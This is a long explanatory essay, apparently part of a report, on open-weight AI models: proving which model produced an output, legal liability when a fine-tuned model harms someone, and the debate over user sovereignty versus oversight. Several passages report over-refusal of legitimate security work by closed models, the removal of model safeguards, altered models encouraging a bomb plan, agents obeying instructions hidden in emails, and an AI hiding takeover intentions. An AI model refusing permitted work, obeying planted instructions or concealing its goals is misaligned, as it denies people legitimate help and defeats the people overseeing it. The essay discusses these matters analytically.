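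In Solberg's system, the client supplies a random number that helps determine r, so the consultant can't keep rerunning the same prompt until she likes the reply. She could still reword the prompt, or refuse to answer until the client sends a number that suits her, so Solberg suggests counting refusals. An auditor could also require a numbered entry in a public log before every run, so that a missing result would be noticeable. But none of these measures would detect runs on a second computer that she doesn't disclose, because a proof about one machine can't show that another was idle.

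This weakness is worst when a run has caused harm, because the owner has reason to prove only the runs that went well. Unless someone required a record beforehand, the person harmed may have no way to show that the run happened.

### Confirming a fact without seeing the data

Zero-knowledge proofs could still let an owner prove which model produced an output without revealing the input. Suppose a clinic uses a model to summarise patients' notes. An inspector might want to know that an approved version of the model wrote a particular summary, but doesn't need to read the notes. In principle, the clinic could prove that the approved weights produced the summary from a file whose hash it had already registered, and reveal nothing else about the file.

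Actual uses are much more modest. *Generating Privacy-Preserving Personalized Advice with Zero-Knowledge Proofs and LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier system that handled only a person's age, height, weight and medical history. It mostly proved simple things, such as that a number lies within a range. An adviser could learn, for example, that somebody is over 65 without learning their exact age.

Enclaves can already offer some of this privacy for a whole model. A model fine-tuned on its owner's messages may reveal parts of them, so the owner has good reason not to give an auditor the weights. With Schnabl and colleagues' method, the auditor would get a score without seeing the weights, and the owner wouldn't see the questions. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, argue that methods for hiding a user's request from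 a host can also be used to check the host's work with little extra computation.

But the more an owner hides, the less an outsider can judge. Solberg's system requires the client to see the whole input, including any standing instructions, because a hidden line could change what the reply means. If the consultant had told the model to recommend her own services, a proof that concealed this instruction would still be valid, but the client would be misled.

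### How much of this is in use in 2026

Most customers still rely on the provider's word about which model is running. In *Verifiable AI Inference*, a personal survey from May, dcolley (2026) observes that contracts for model services don't typically link the model a customer is billed for to the weights that ran. Governments have a similar problem with the largest training runs. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that rules based on the amount of computing used in training depend on developers' own reports, because there is no technical way to verify those reports.

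Companies are beginning to sell zero-knowledge proofs of model inference. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding on 11 August 2026 and said it had made such proofs practical. The company describes its published figures as alpha results from a single H100 GPU, with a limit of 16,000 tokens and some of the model's arithmetic converted to integers.

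Sable is free to download, so an owner with the right equipment can try it. Its proof for Qwen3-32B needed 37 GiB of graphics memory, more than Buterin's laptop has. A proof for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model of similar size that uses a tenth of its weights for each token, needed 18 GiB, which would fit on the laptop. This second proof also needed 72 GiB of ordinary memory, and Solberg timed it only on the 96 GB processor, where it took 85 seconds.

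## Who answers for harm done by a model that someone has fine-tuned?

Suppose a company releases a language model's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. A hobbyist fine-tunes the model on posts from diet and fitness forums and uploads his version to Hugging Face under a username. A self-employed nutrition adviser downloads it, runs it on her own machine and uses it to write a meal plan for a client with kidney disease. The plan is high in potassium, which damaged kidneys cannot remove well, and the client ends up in hospital with a dangerous heart rhythm.

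The client might have a claim against the developer, the hobbyist or the adviser. He has to find whichever one he pursues, show that they owed him a duty, and prove that he was harmed because they failed to meet it.

### Finding the people involved

The client can easily find the adviser, because he has her name and invoices. But he may not know she used a model unless she tells him or a court makes her hand over her records.

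The developer's name is on the model, but the company may be based on another continent. The EU's AI Act normally requires a foreign developer to appoint a representative in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), that duty doesn't apply to most models released under a free and open-source licence. The client may therefore have to sue in the United States or China.

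The hobbyist is known only by a username. Hugging Face may have an email address for him, but the client would probably need a court order to get it, and the address may not identify him. The adviser also has to know which of many similar versions she ran. If she kept the file, its hash will identify the upload, though that alone doesn't prove that the model in the file wrote the plan.

### Duties under the AI Act

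The AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, the person or company that develops it and places it on the EU market. Providers must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that uploads its model to someone else's site is still the provider.

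The provider of a free and open-source model doesn't have to prepare the first two items, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The Commission rules out limits based on the number of users, so Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 would not qualify. The Commission does accept proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. It is harder to tell whether Inkling's policy qualifies, because it also restricts fairly ordinary activities and Thinking Machines can extend it at any time.

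Even an exempt developer has to publish a description of its model's capabilities and limitations, which the adviser could read. But that description would cover the original model, not the version that the hobbyist trained on forum posts.

The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties it places on users. This covers the hobbyist when he chats with his model at home, but not the adviser, who is working. Her duties are probably still light, because the heaviest ones apply to a list of high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets credit. Dietary advice isn't on that list unless regulators treat the model as a medical device.

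The personal exemption covers using a model but not publishing one. Even so, the hobbyist probably has no provider's duties, because under the Act a model reaches the market only when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Giving a model away can still be commercial if it promotes a business, but he published his for fun.

### How much fine-tuning makes someone a provider?

If the hobbyist did have a business, he could in principle become the provider of his own version. The Commission would treat him as one only if his changes made a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One sign of this is that the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If he can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22, and a hundred times that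 if the original model has systemic risk.

A common estimate of the computing used in training multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Suppose that the developer's model uses 3 billion parameters for each token, and that the hobbyist trained it on 10 million tokens. His run took

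6 × 3 billion × 10 million = 1.8 × 10^17 operations,

which is about 185,000 times below the fallback threshold. A graphics card that managed 50 trillion operations a second would finish his run in an hour and would take 21 years to reach the threshold.

He would be even further from the threshold if he knew how the original was trained. For a model that the developer trained on 30 trillion tokens, the same estimate gives 5.4 × 10^23 operations. A third of that is a million times the compute of his run, so he would in effect have to train the model on another 10 trillion tokens.

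The Commission's *General FAQ* says that fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Those who become providers must document only their own changes and new training data.

The threshold measures how much someone trained a model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is. Gomes objects that removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing, so the modifications that matter most fall below it. The Commission might answer that the threshold is only indicative. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's systemic risk, and an hour's training that removes a very capable model's refusals could do that. But the *General FAQ* presents the one-third figure as the rule, and a regulator would have trouble departing from it.

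None of this determines whether the client gets any money. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, but fines don't compensate him, and the Commission states that the guidelines it has issued don't apply to liability law.

### The new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, is the more relevant law for compensation in the EU. It makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products even if they took reasonable care. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. The Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems.

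The Directive covers injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. The client could claim for his hospital bills and lost wages. If the adviser had instead given financial advice that lost him €50,000, he would get nothing under the Directive, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI*, a German article on the reform, gives a similar example of a bad career tip from a language model.

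The developer could argue that even the meal plan is outside the Directive, because information isn't a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured, but the court held that the mistake didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A court could treat a meal plan the same way. But the newspaper only carried the advice, whereas here the software produced it, and the Directive was written with software in mind. The client seems to have the better argument, but no court has settled the question.

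The Directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects hobbyists but may not protect a developer that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services, since that is probably commercial activity. It is also unclear whether weights count as open-source software when the training data and code stay private.

### Who is the manufacturer of a fine-tuned model?

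Someone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially or puts it into service in a business, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. In the client's case, one person modified the product and another supplied it or put it into service.

| Person | Substantially modified the model? | Supplied or used it in business? | Manufacturer of the fine-tuned version? |
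|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Probably | No | Probably not |
| Adviser, who ran it unchanged | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Adviser, if she had fine-tuned it further | Probably | Yes | Probably |

On this reading, the fine-tuned version that hurt the client may have no manufacturer he can sue. Gomes writes that those who deploy modified models bear product liability under the Directive, but its text applies to people who modify a model and doesn't seem to cover those who only deploy it.

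The last row should worry any professional who wants a model of their own. If the adviser had spent an evening training the model on her old meal plans, she might have become its manufacturer, liable for its defects even if she had been careful. According to Computer Weekly, too, training an AI on one's own data could amount to a substantial modification. The hour of computing is far too little to matter under the AI Act, but it could be enough to make her liable as a manufacturer.

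The Directive has no computing threshold. Where product safety rules don't define a substantial modification, the Directive treats a change to a product's performance, purpose or type as substantial if the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee it and it creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Turning a general model into a diet specialist could qualify, but it might not if the developer's assessment had foreseen that people would fine-tune the model for health advice. A developer that anticipates how people will fine-tune its model may therefore find it harder to pass responsibility to them.

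A modifier can escape liability by proving that the damage came from a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. For example, someone who fits new brakes to a bicycle can show that the original frame broke. A fine-tuner has no such part to point to, because even a small adapter affects how the model processes nearly every request.

### Does an open licence leave the developer in control?

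The developer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within the developer's control. Under the Directive, this includes modifications by others that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to".

The Apache 2.0 licence authorises anyone to modify the work. Taken literally, the definition would therefore make the developer responsible for every substantial modification of its model. The fine-tuner would not count as a manufacturer, because he acted within the developer's control.

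That would be a strange result for a company that can't see, correct or withdraw the hobbyist's version. According to the Directive's introduction, a manufacturer also doesn't consent to someone connecting another component merely by making this technically possible or by not prohibiting it. A court could extend that reasoning to a developer's general permission to everyone. But permitting something goes further than not prohibiting it, so the client's lawyer would have a respectable argument. This may become the most important question in the Directive for companies that release weights.

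### When the new rules apply

The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. It doesn't cover the original releases of Inkling and Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026. But a fine-tuned version of either model that someone puts into business use after 9 December can count as a new product, and the Directive can then apply to it.

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many states were slow to pass them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished about four months before the deadline. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. Germany later published its law on 27 October 2026.

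If the client lives in a state without a new law, he generally can't rely on the Directive directly against a private company, although judges there must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, a German news report, points out that even where there is a new law, the courts still have to work out when a software fault justifies compensation.

### Proving what went wrong

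The Directive gives some help to a client who can't see inside a model. Once he has made his claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the client shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. He doesn't have to explain how the model works. Reed Smith notes that the proposals in Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may make this presumption easier to obtain.

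Germany's law goes further by letting a court also order disclosure from people who aren't being sued, such as suppliers and software companies, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If the client sued the developer, the court might order the adviser to produce her copy of the model and the instructions she gave it. People outside the case can refuse in order to protect trade secrets, and the court doesn't presume a defect if they fail to comply.

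But a court can't obtain logs that the adviser never kept. If the adviser has also replaced the model, the client may have only the meal plan as evidence.

If the files survive, the client still has to separate the hobbyist's contribution from the developer's. An expert could give the original and fine-tuned models the same request many times and count how often each writes a dangerous plan. If this happens at a rate r₀ for the original and a higher rate r₁ for the fine-tuned version, the chance that fine-tuning was responsible for any one dangerous plan is roughly

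(r₁ − r₀) ÷ r₁,

assuming that fine-tuning only adds dangerous answers and doesn't prevent any. For GPT-3.5 Turbo in Qi, Zeng and colleagues' experiment (5.5% before fine-tuning, 31.8% after), this gives 83%. For Gemma 1.1 in Qi, Panda and colleagues' experiment (1.8% and 2.0%), it gives 10%.

In an American civil case, the client usually has to show that his claim is more likely true than not. He could probably use the first set of figures to blame the fine-tuning, but not the second. An expert would also need to know the adviser's instructions to the model to reproduce the conditions in which it wrote the plan.

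### Negligence and product liability in the United States

An American client would rely mainly on state law. To win a negligence claim, he has to show that somebody owed him reasonable care, failed to provide it and injured him as a result. His claim against the adviser is strong because a competent nutrition adviser checks the potassium in a kidney patient's diet, and using a model to write the plan doesn't excuse her from doing so.

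The claim against the hobbyist is weaker. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the contents of the book weren't a product and that its publisher had no duty to check them. The hobbyist could argue that he, too, only published something, but he chose the training data, whereas the publisher hadn't written the book. Describing the model as "experimental, not for medical use" would help him, while describing it as "safe for kidney patients" would hurt him badly.

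American product liability can also apply when no one was careless, but generally only to businesses that sell or distribute products. That probably excludes the hobbyist, and also the adviser, who sells a service. The developer could argue that software isn't a product, a question that remains unsettled in many states, or that someone substantially changed the model after its release. In many states, the second argument fails if the developer should have foreseen the change.

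If the client had lost only money, he would be left mostly with a claim against the adviser, who had a contract with him. American courts usually reject negligence and product liability claims between strangers for purely financial loss.

### California's AB 316 and the frontier laws

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That wording covers all three people in the client's case.

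None of them is automatically liable. The client still has to prove his claim, and the defendants can dispute causation, argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, or blame one another. The adviser can argue that the hobbyist described the model misleadingly, but not that the model acted alone.

California's SB 53 regulates developers of frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A person counts as a frontier developer only if they used or intend to use that much computing themselves. The hobbyist's run is more than 500 million times smaller. The wording suggests that even someone who fine-tunes another company's frontier model doesn't have to count the computing used to train the original. Most of the duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

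New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's definitions. A frontier AI law in another state, such as Illinois, would apply to the hobbyist only if it left out these tests. State officials enforce the California and New York laws, so the client couldn't use them to claim compensation, even from a developer that broke them.

### What a licence can enforce

Apache 2.0 disclaims warranties and excludes most liability, which may stop the adviser from recovering her losses from the developer or the hobbyist. The client never accepted the licence, so it generally doesn't limit his claim. The Directive also bars manufacturers from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured person.

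Developers can also prohibit harmful uses in their licences, but they have trouble enforcing these terms. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite Meta's open-weight models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. A developer usually learns of a breach only if somebody else reports it.

Even a developer that discovers a breach may lack a strong legal remedy. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence could infringe copyright, which allows a court to order the user to stop. But in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to a right that copyright protects, such as copying. The maker of *World of Warcraft* therefore couldn't treat breaches of its ban on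 programs that play the game automatically as copyright infringement.

A ban on giving medical advice looks more like the game's ban than a restriction on copying, and it is uncertain whether copyright protects weights at all. The developer could probably sue only for breach of contract, and would struggle to show that the adviser's meal plan had cost it money.

A prohibition in the licence can still matter in the client's own case. If the adviser ignored a term forbidding unlicensed medical advice, that is some evidence that she was careless. The prohibition also helps the developer show that it gave a warning, although under the Directive a warning alone doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe.

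### Decided cases

No court seems to have divided responsibility among the developer, fine-tuner and user of an open-weight model. The closest decisions concern professionals and companies that used someone else's closed model or offered a chatbot to the public.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions invented by ChatGPT and then stood by them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after his trip. A Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to compensate him. Both decisions weaken the adviser's position, because they hold people responsible for what a model wrote when they relied on it or put it in front of customers.

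*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is more relevant to the developer. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son used the company's chatbots and then killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead, including a claim that Google was liable as the supplier of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the defendants were liable. The ruling shows only that a company further up the supply chain may have to defend itself in court.

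### Should responsibility follow control?

In *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on his site dri.es, Dries Buytaert argues that each person should answer for the choices they controlled. Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source program for building websites. He says that someone who uses Drupal for a fraudulent site is responsible for that use, but the Drupal project is responsible for how it handles security flaws in its code. For AI, he would hold developers responsible for testing and release, hosts for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse.

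This fits much of the client's case. The developer chose how to train and test the original, the hobbyist chose the forum posts, and the adviser chose to use the plan without checking it. It also explains why the adviser has the weakest defence, because she had the last chance to prevent the harm and was the only one of the three who knew about the client's kidneys.

The scheme is less clear about the hobbyist. Buytaert mentions that someone may fine-tune a model, but gives fine-tuners no duties of their own. Presumably the hobbyist counts as the developer of his version, although he may not know how to test it. The adviser doesn't fit neatly either, because she was careless but didn't misuse the model deliberately.

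A developer that publishes a model's weights chooses to do so and knows that people will alter them, since that is much of the reason for releasing weights. This weakens any argument that it isn't responsible because it lost control on publication. It could also have known that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident. The Commission justifies its one-third threshold partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. That suggests the provider can be expected to foresee the effects of smaller ones.

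Buytaert's own example of bars supports this objection. In many American states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable for harm he does after leaving. But the bar can see that the customer is drunk, while the developer knows nothing about the hobbyist. It seems reasonable to hold the developer responsible if ordinary fine-tuning removes its model's safeguards and the developer neither tested for this nor warned anyone. It seems much less reasonable to hold it responsible for bad diet advice that someone else put into the training data.

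A court might find the hobbyist mostly to blame, but he may have no savings or insurance to compensate the client. The law often lets an injured person collect the full amount from any one of the people liable for the same damage, and the Directive does this for manufacturers. If the client's loss is €60,000 and both the developer and the hobbyist are liable, the developer may have to pay all of it and try to recover a share from the hobbyist. This protects the client, but it means that who pays depends partly on who has money. Another option is a compensation fund. At a hearing reported in the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), Germany's federation of consumer organisations suggested one modelled on the country's fund for customers of failed travel companies, if experience shows a need for it.

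The client at least knows who the adviser is. If the same meal plan had come from an anonymous account, the person running the model would have owned it just as fully and might have been just as liable, but the client would not have known whom to sue. A person can be responsible for harm done by a model they own even when nobody can trace it to them. Under the Directive, the three-year period for bringing a claim starts only when the injured person knows, or should know, who is liable. But the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, even if the injured person never finds out.

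## Does a user's right to decide conflict with oversight by others?

A lawsuit comes only after someone has been hurt, and only if that person can find the model's owner. Many people therefore want earlier oversight, meaning any power that lets someone other than the owner see, judge or stop what a model does. Others defend user sovereignty, the claim that the person who runs a model should decide what it does.

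### The case for letting the owner decide

Eric Hartford, who makes versions of open-weight models without their usual refusals, writes in *Uncensored Models*, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." His toaster, car, lighter and knife do what he wants, and he sees no reason why a model on his own machine should decide whether to answer him.

Hartford's other arguments don't depend on ownership. The open models he worked on had learned when to refuse from ChatGPT's answers, so they reflected OpenAI's idea of what is acceptable, which he considers American and left-leaning. He thinks every religious and political group should have a model that suits it. He also points out that refusals get in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with murderers in it.

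A reader commenting on the essay asked how Hartford could remove "biased" answers without adding a bias of his own. He probably can't, but people who dislike his version can download someone else's, whereas customers of a closed model have to accept whatever its developer chose.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who made the safeguard-removal tool that NPR reported on, is more worried about concentrated power. In the WXXI News version of that report, he argues that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, they would keep their power forever. He also says that leaving a few companies to decide what is acceptable creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He compares AI to a search engine and says that criminals use models because models are tools.

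The AI researcher Colin Raffel (2025), in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, wants each person to have a model made for them. His own would write in his voice and know his tastes, and an employer who wanted to use it would have to work with him. Automation might then make individual workers more valuable, instead of moving their pay to AI companies. (The essay has the date June 2025 but links to a post from April 2026, so the year is probably a slip.)

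Raffel says this requires a way to stop people stealing personal models. Theft may not be the main problem, though, because an employer with ten years of someone's work emails could train a model to imitate that person fairly well without taking anything from their laptop.

He also admits that open weights make malicious use easier, which concerns him more than how hard the models are to set up. He still prefers open models, but with safeguards that take so much computing to remove that misuse isn't worth the money. He and Hartford disagree here, because such safeguards would also hinder an owner who meant no harm.

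### Is a model like a knife?

Hartford ends by telling readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, just as they are with a knife. His argument from ownership then has four premises:

1. The machine is mine.
2. The model running on it is a tool.
3. A tool should do what its owner wants.
4. Whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results.

He concludes that nobody else should decide what the model will do for him.

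A user owns the machine if it is a laptop on his desk, but not if he rents a computer in a data centre. But owning a thing doesn't entitle someone to use it however they like. For example, people who own loudspeakers still can't play them at full volume at 3 a.m. in a block of flats.

Cars are a particularly awkward example for Hartford. Owners generally have to register them and, in many places, get them inspected. Most American states also require liability insurance to protect the public, according to a policy guide from the insurer Hagerty. The guide adds that customers can decline this cover if they don't drive the car on the street.

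That exception also supports Hartford's position, because it shows that these rules mostly cover the use of cars on public roads. What someone does with a car in their own barn is largely their own business, and using a model to draft a novel at home seems similar. But a model with an email account can affect other people whenever it is online, like a car on a public road, and it has no equivalent of a number plate to identify its owner.

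The comparison with a knife also overlooks that a model can encourage its user, which a knife can't do and search engines mostly don't. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at an American counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that some altered models respond with cheerful encouragement when a user describes a plan to build a bomb. He worries about the effect on people who have nobody else to talk to.

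An agent can also act while its owner is asleep. If it misreads an instruction and sends 500 people a false demand for payment, its owner hasn't used it to do that the way someone uses a knife to cut bread. The agent might be more like a dog, which can bite a stranger when its owner isn't looking, even though the owner has trained it. The law often requires dogs to be kept on a lead, as well as making owners pay for bites.

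Weidmann may still be right that models are tools in one important sense, since only people can deserve punishment or pay damages. But even if only people can be blamed for what a model does, it doesn't follow that the model's owner should be free of supervision.

People also don't expect every tool to do whatever its owner wants. Many colour photocopiers won't copy banknotes, and few owners feel wronged. That limit is narrow and protects other people. Hartford has a much better case against a model that won't help write a fictional murder, because that limit is broad and it is hard to see whom it protects.

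Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it obey its owner, since it may follow an instruction hidden in a stranger's email. An owner who wants a computer that does what they ask still needs some safeguards, and should check that whoever removed the refusals didn't weaken those safeguards too.

The premise about responsibility is the weakest. It works well if the victim can find the user, the user can pay, and money can put things right. Suppose an agent does €10 million of damage, the victims have a 50% chance of identifying its owner, and he has savings of €50,000. On average he will pay

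0.5 × €50,000 = €25,000,

or one four-hundredth of the damage. Compulsory insurance partly solves this for cars, but nobody requires it for models. And if the harm is a death, no payment repairs it.

The argument gives owners a strong claim to make decisions whose consequences fall on themselves or on people who have agreed to them, but it doesn't give them a right to put strangers at risk. Hartford accepts something like this limit for public services when he calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular chatbots to resist dangerous questions. His reason for treating a home computer differently must be that what happens there affects only its owner, which is often true but not always.

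### What can go wrong with oversight

People who might be harmed by someone else's model usually have no say in how the owner runs it, and may not know it exists. Oversight gives somebody the power to act for them before any harm occurs. It becomes more necessary as models do more without supervision, but also more difficult. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits of AI developers, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

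Overseers also make mistakes. For example, closed models refused to read Hugging Face's attack log, and The Indian Express reports that several security researchers have complained of similar refusals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A large provider's mistake affects every customer at once, rather than just one owner's model.

Another problem is surveillance. A person or program has to read a request to judge whether it is dangerous, and many people run a model at home to keep their requests private.

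An overseer can also misuse the power to block harmful answers. In *The other side of AI safety*, an article from LMU Munich, the researchers Ball and Hackemann point out that the methods that stop a model from giving dangerous information can also block legitimate information. A government could use the same methods that block bomb recipes to hide information about a massacre.

Even the developer of a closed model doesn't have full control over it. Export controls kept Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), although Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the flaw that prompted the controls. Customers had no part in the decision.

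The companies that warn about open models often compete with them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed developers stand to gain if governments scrutinize open weights more closely. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is among those who call this regulatory capture, where safety rules end up protecting the largest companies. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* reports that in November Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of exaggerating the danger to stay in control.

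Supporters of open weights have financial interests too, so motives are a poor way to tell which side is right. People who download models need chips to run them, and Nvidia sells most of those chips. It now also owns Hugging Face, where many of them get the models. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* points out that Meta makes its money from advertising, so giving weights away costs it little and hurts rivals that charge for access.

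### The letter of July 2026

These arguments became urgent when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Trump administration had accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and was considering action against them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The year before, the Commerce Department had considered requiring American companies to get a licence to use some Chinese developers' models.

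On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations replied with an open letter. The signatories listed in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) include Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. According to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the letter the subject of his first post on X, which had more than 11 million views within hours.

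OpenAI and Google were missing at first but signed the letter over the following weekend, while Anthropic did not sign. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX.

The letter argues that open weights let small companies and universities use advanced AI without paying top prices, create competition, and keep customers from depending on a single provider. It acknowledges that they carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and altered versions are hard to trace. But it opposes a ban, arguing that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI attackers use, and that many independent researchers will find more faults than one company can. It also warns that relying on a few closed models means one failure can affect many systems at once.

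It asks the government to help startups and researchers get computing power, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". It also asks officials not to treat all distillation as theft. Shepard (2026) notes in Fortune that it never mentions China or Moonshot, although they prompted the argument.

The letter gives Hartford limited support. It is mostly about organisations controlling their data and choosing their suppliers, and it doesn't claim that a person has a right to remove a model's safeguards. It treats altered versions that can't be traced as one of the risks.

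### Amodei's reply

Anthropic published Amodei's answer on 27 July. He writes that the company has never called for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good".

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it to win lasting military superiority or repress its own people. Open weights hardly affect this risk, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that the models themselves will have serious faults. He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones in these cases, because outsiders can't easily add safeguards, monitor use or withdraw a copy. But forbidding American businesses to use open-weight models wouldn't help, because the people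 he worries about are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

He proposes instead that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He adds that the testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

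| Question | The letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Should the United States ban open-weight models? | No | No |
| Do they widen access and give customers more control? | Yes | Yes |
| Do they strengthen competition? | Yes | Yes, at least for some uses |
| Do they make safeguards easier to develop? | Yes, because more people can examine and improve them | Not necessarily |
| Does wide access help defenders more than attackers? | It strengthens defenders, who need comparable models | Perhaps the reverse, especially in biology |
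| What should happen about distillation? | Targeted action against unlawful copying only | Targeted action against industrial-scale copying |
| What should justify restrictions? | Real and demonstrated harms | The results of tests before release |

The letter and Amodei agree on more than the headlines suggested, and part of their disagreement about attackers and defenders may come from their different examples. The letter's example is hacking, where a defender with the same model can find the same flaw and repair it, perhaps within hours. Amodei's is a pandemic, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Each could be right about their own example, in which case no single rule about open weights would suit both.

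The harder disagreement is over timing. The letter calls for protections tied to harm that has already happened, while Amodei wants tests before anyone can download the model. His case is especially strong for open weights because nobody can undo a release. But he doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails. The test would only be a warning if the developer could still release the model. If the developer never could, his policy would in effect ban the most capable open models, though not all open models.

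Huang's position has since moved a little closer to Amodei's. In a statement prepared for a congressional interview on 1 December, he supported both open and closed models, with "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards", according to *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* in Tom's Hardware. The phrase does not specify who would do the evaluation or whether it would be compulsory.

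### Waiting for the first shock

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long worried about AI, takes neither side in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He writes that an AI can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open. If AI becomes central to life, he thinks open weights could determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He also expects criminals to use open-weight models, and doubts that governments will allow open weights in the long run.

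He would nevertheless wait, because he thinks people hate paying to prevent a disaster but rush to act after a small one. He therefore thinks campaigners should push for early action only where a small disaster wouldn't come first, or would come too late. An AI planning to take over might hide its intentions until it was ready, so that danger calls for early action. Criminal hacking doesn't, because the first billion-dollar attack would bring a crackdown long before the internet collapsed.

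He applies the same reasoning to biological weapons. He argues that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, and that an attack that kills two people instead of one would be enough to make governments act. He admits that such attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that none might happen between those two stages.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Getting from twice to about 1,000 times takes nine doublings, since 2 × 2⁹ = 1,024. If each doubling takes four months, that is three years. If AI-assisted attacks happen at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in three years is

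e^(−3λ).

With one attack every five years (λ = 0.2), the probability of no warning is 0.55. With one a year, it is 0.05. These rates are invented, but they show that Alexander's plan depends on small attacks being fairly common. He expects AI to make them more common, which helps his argument.

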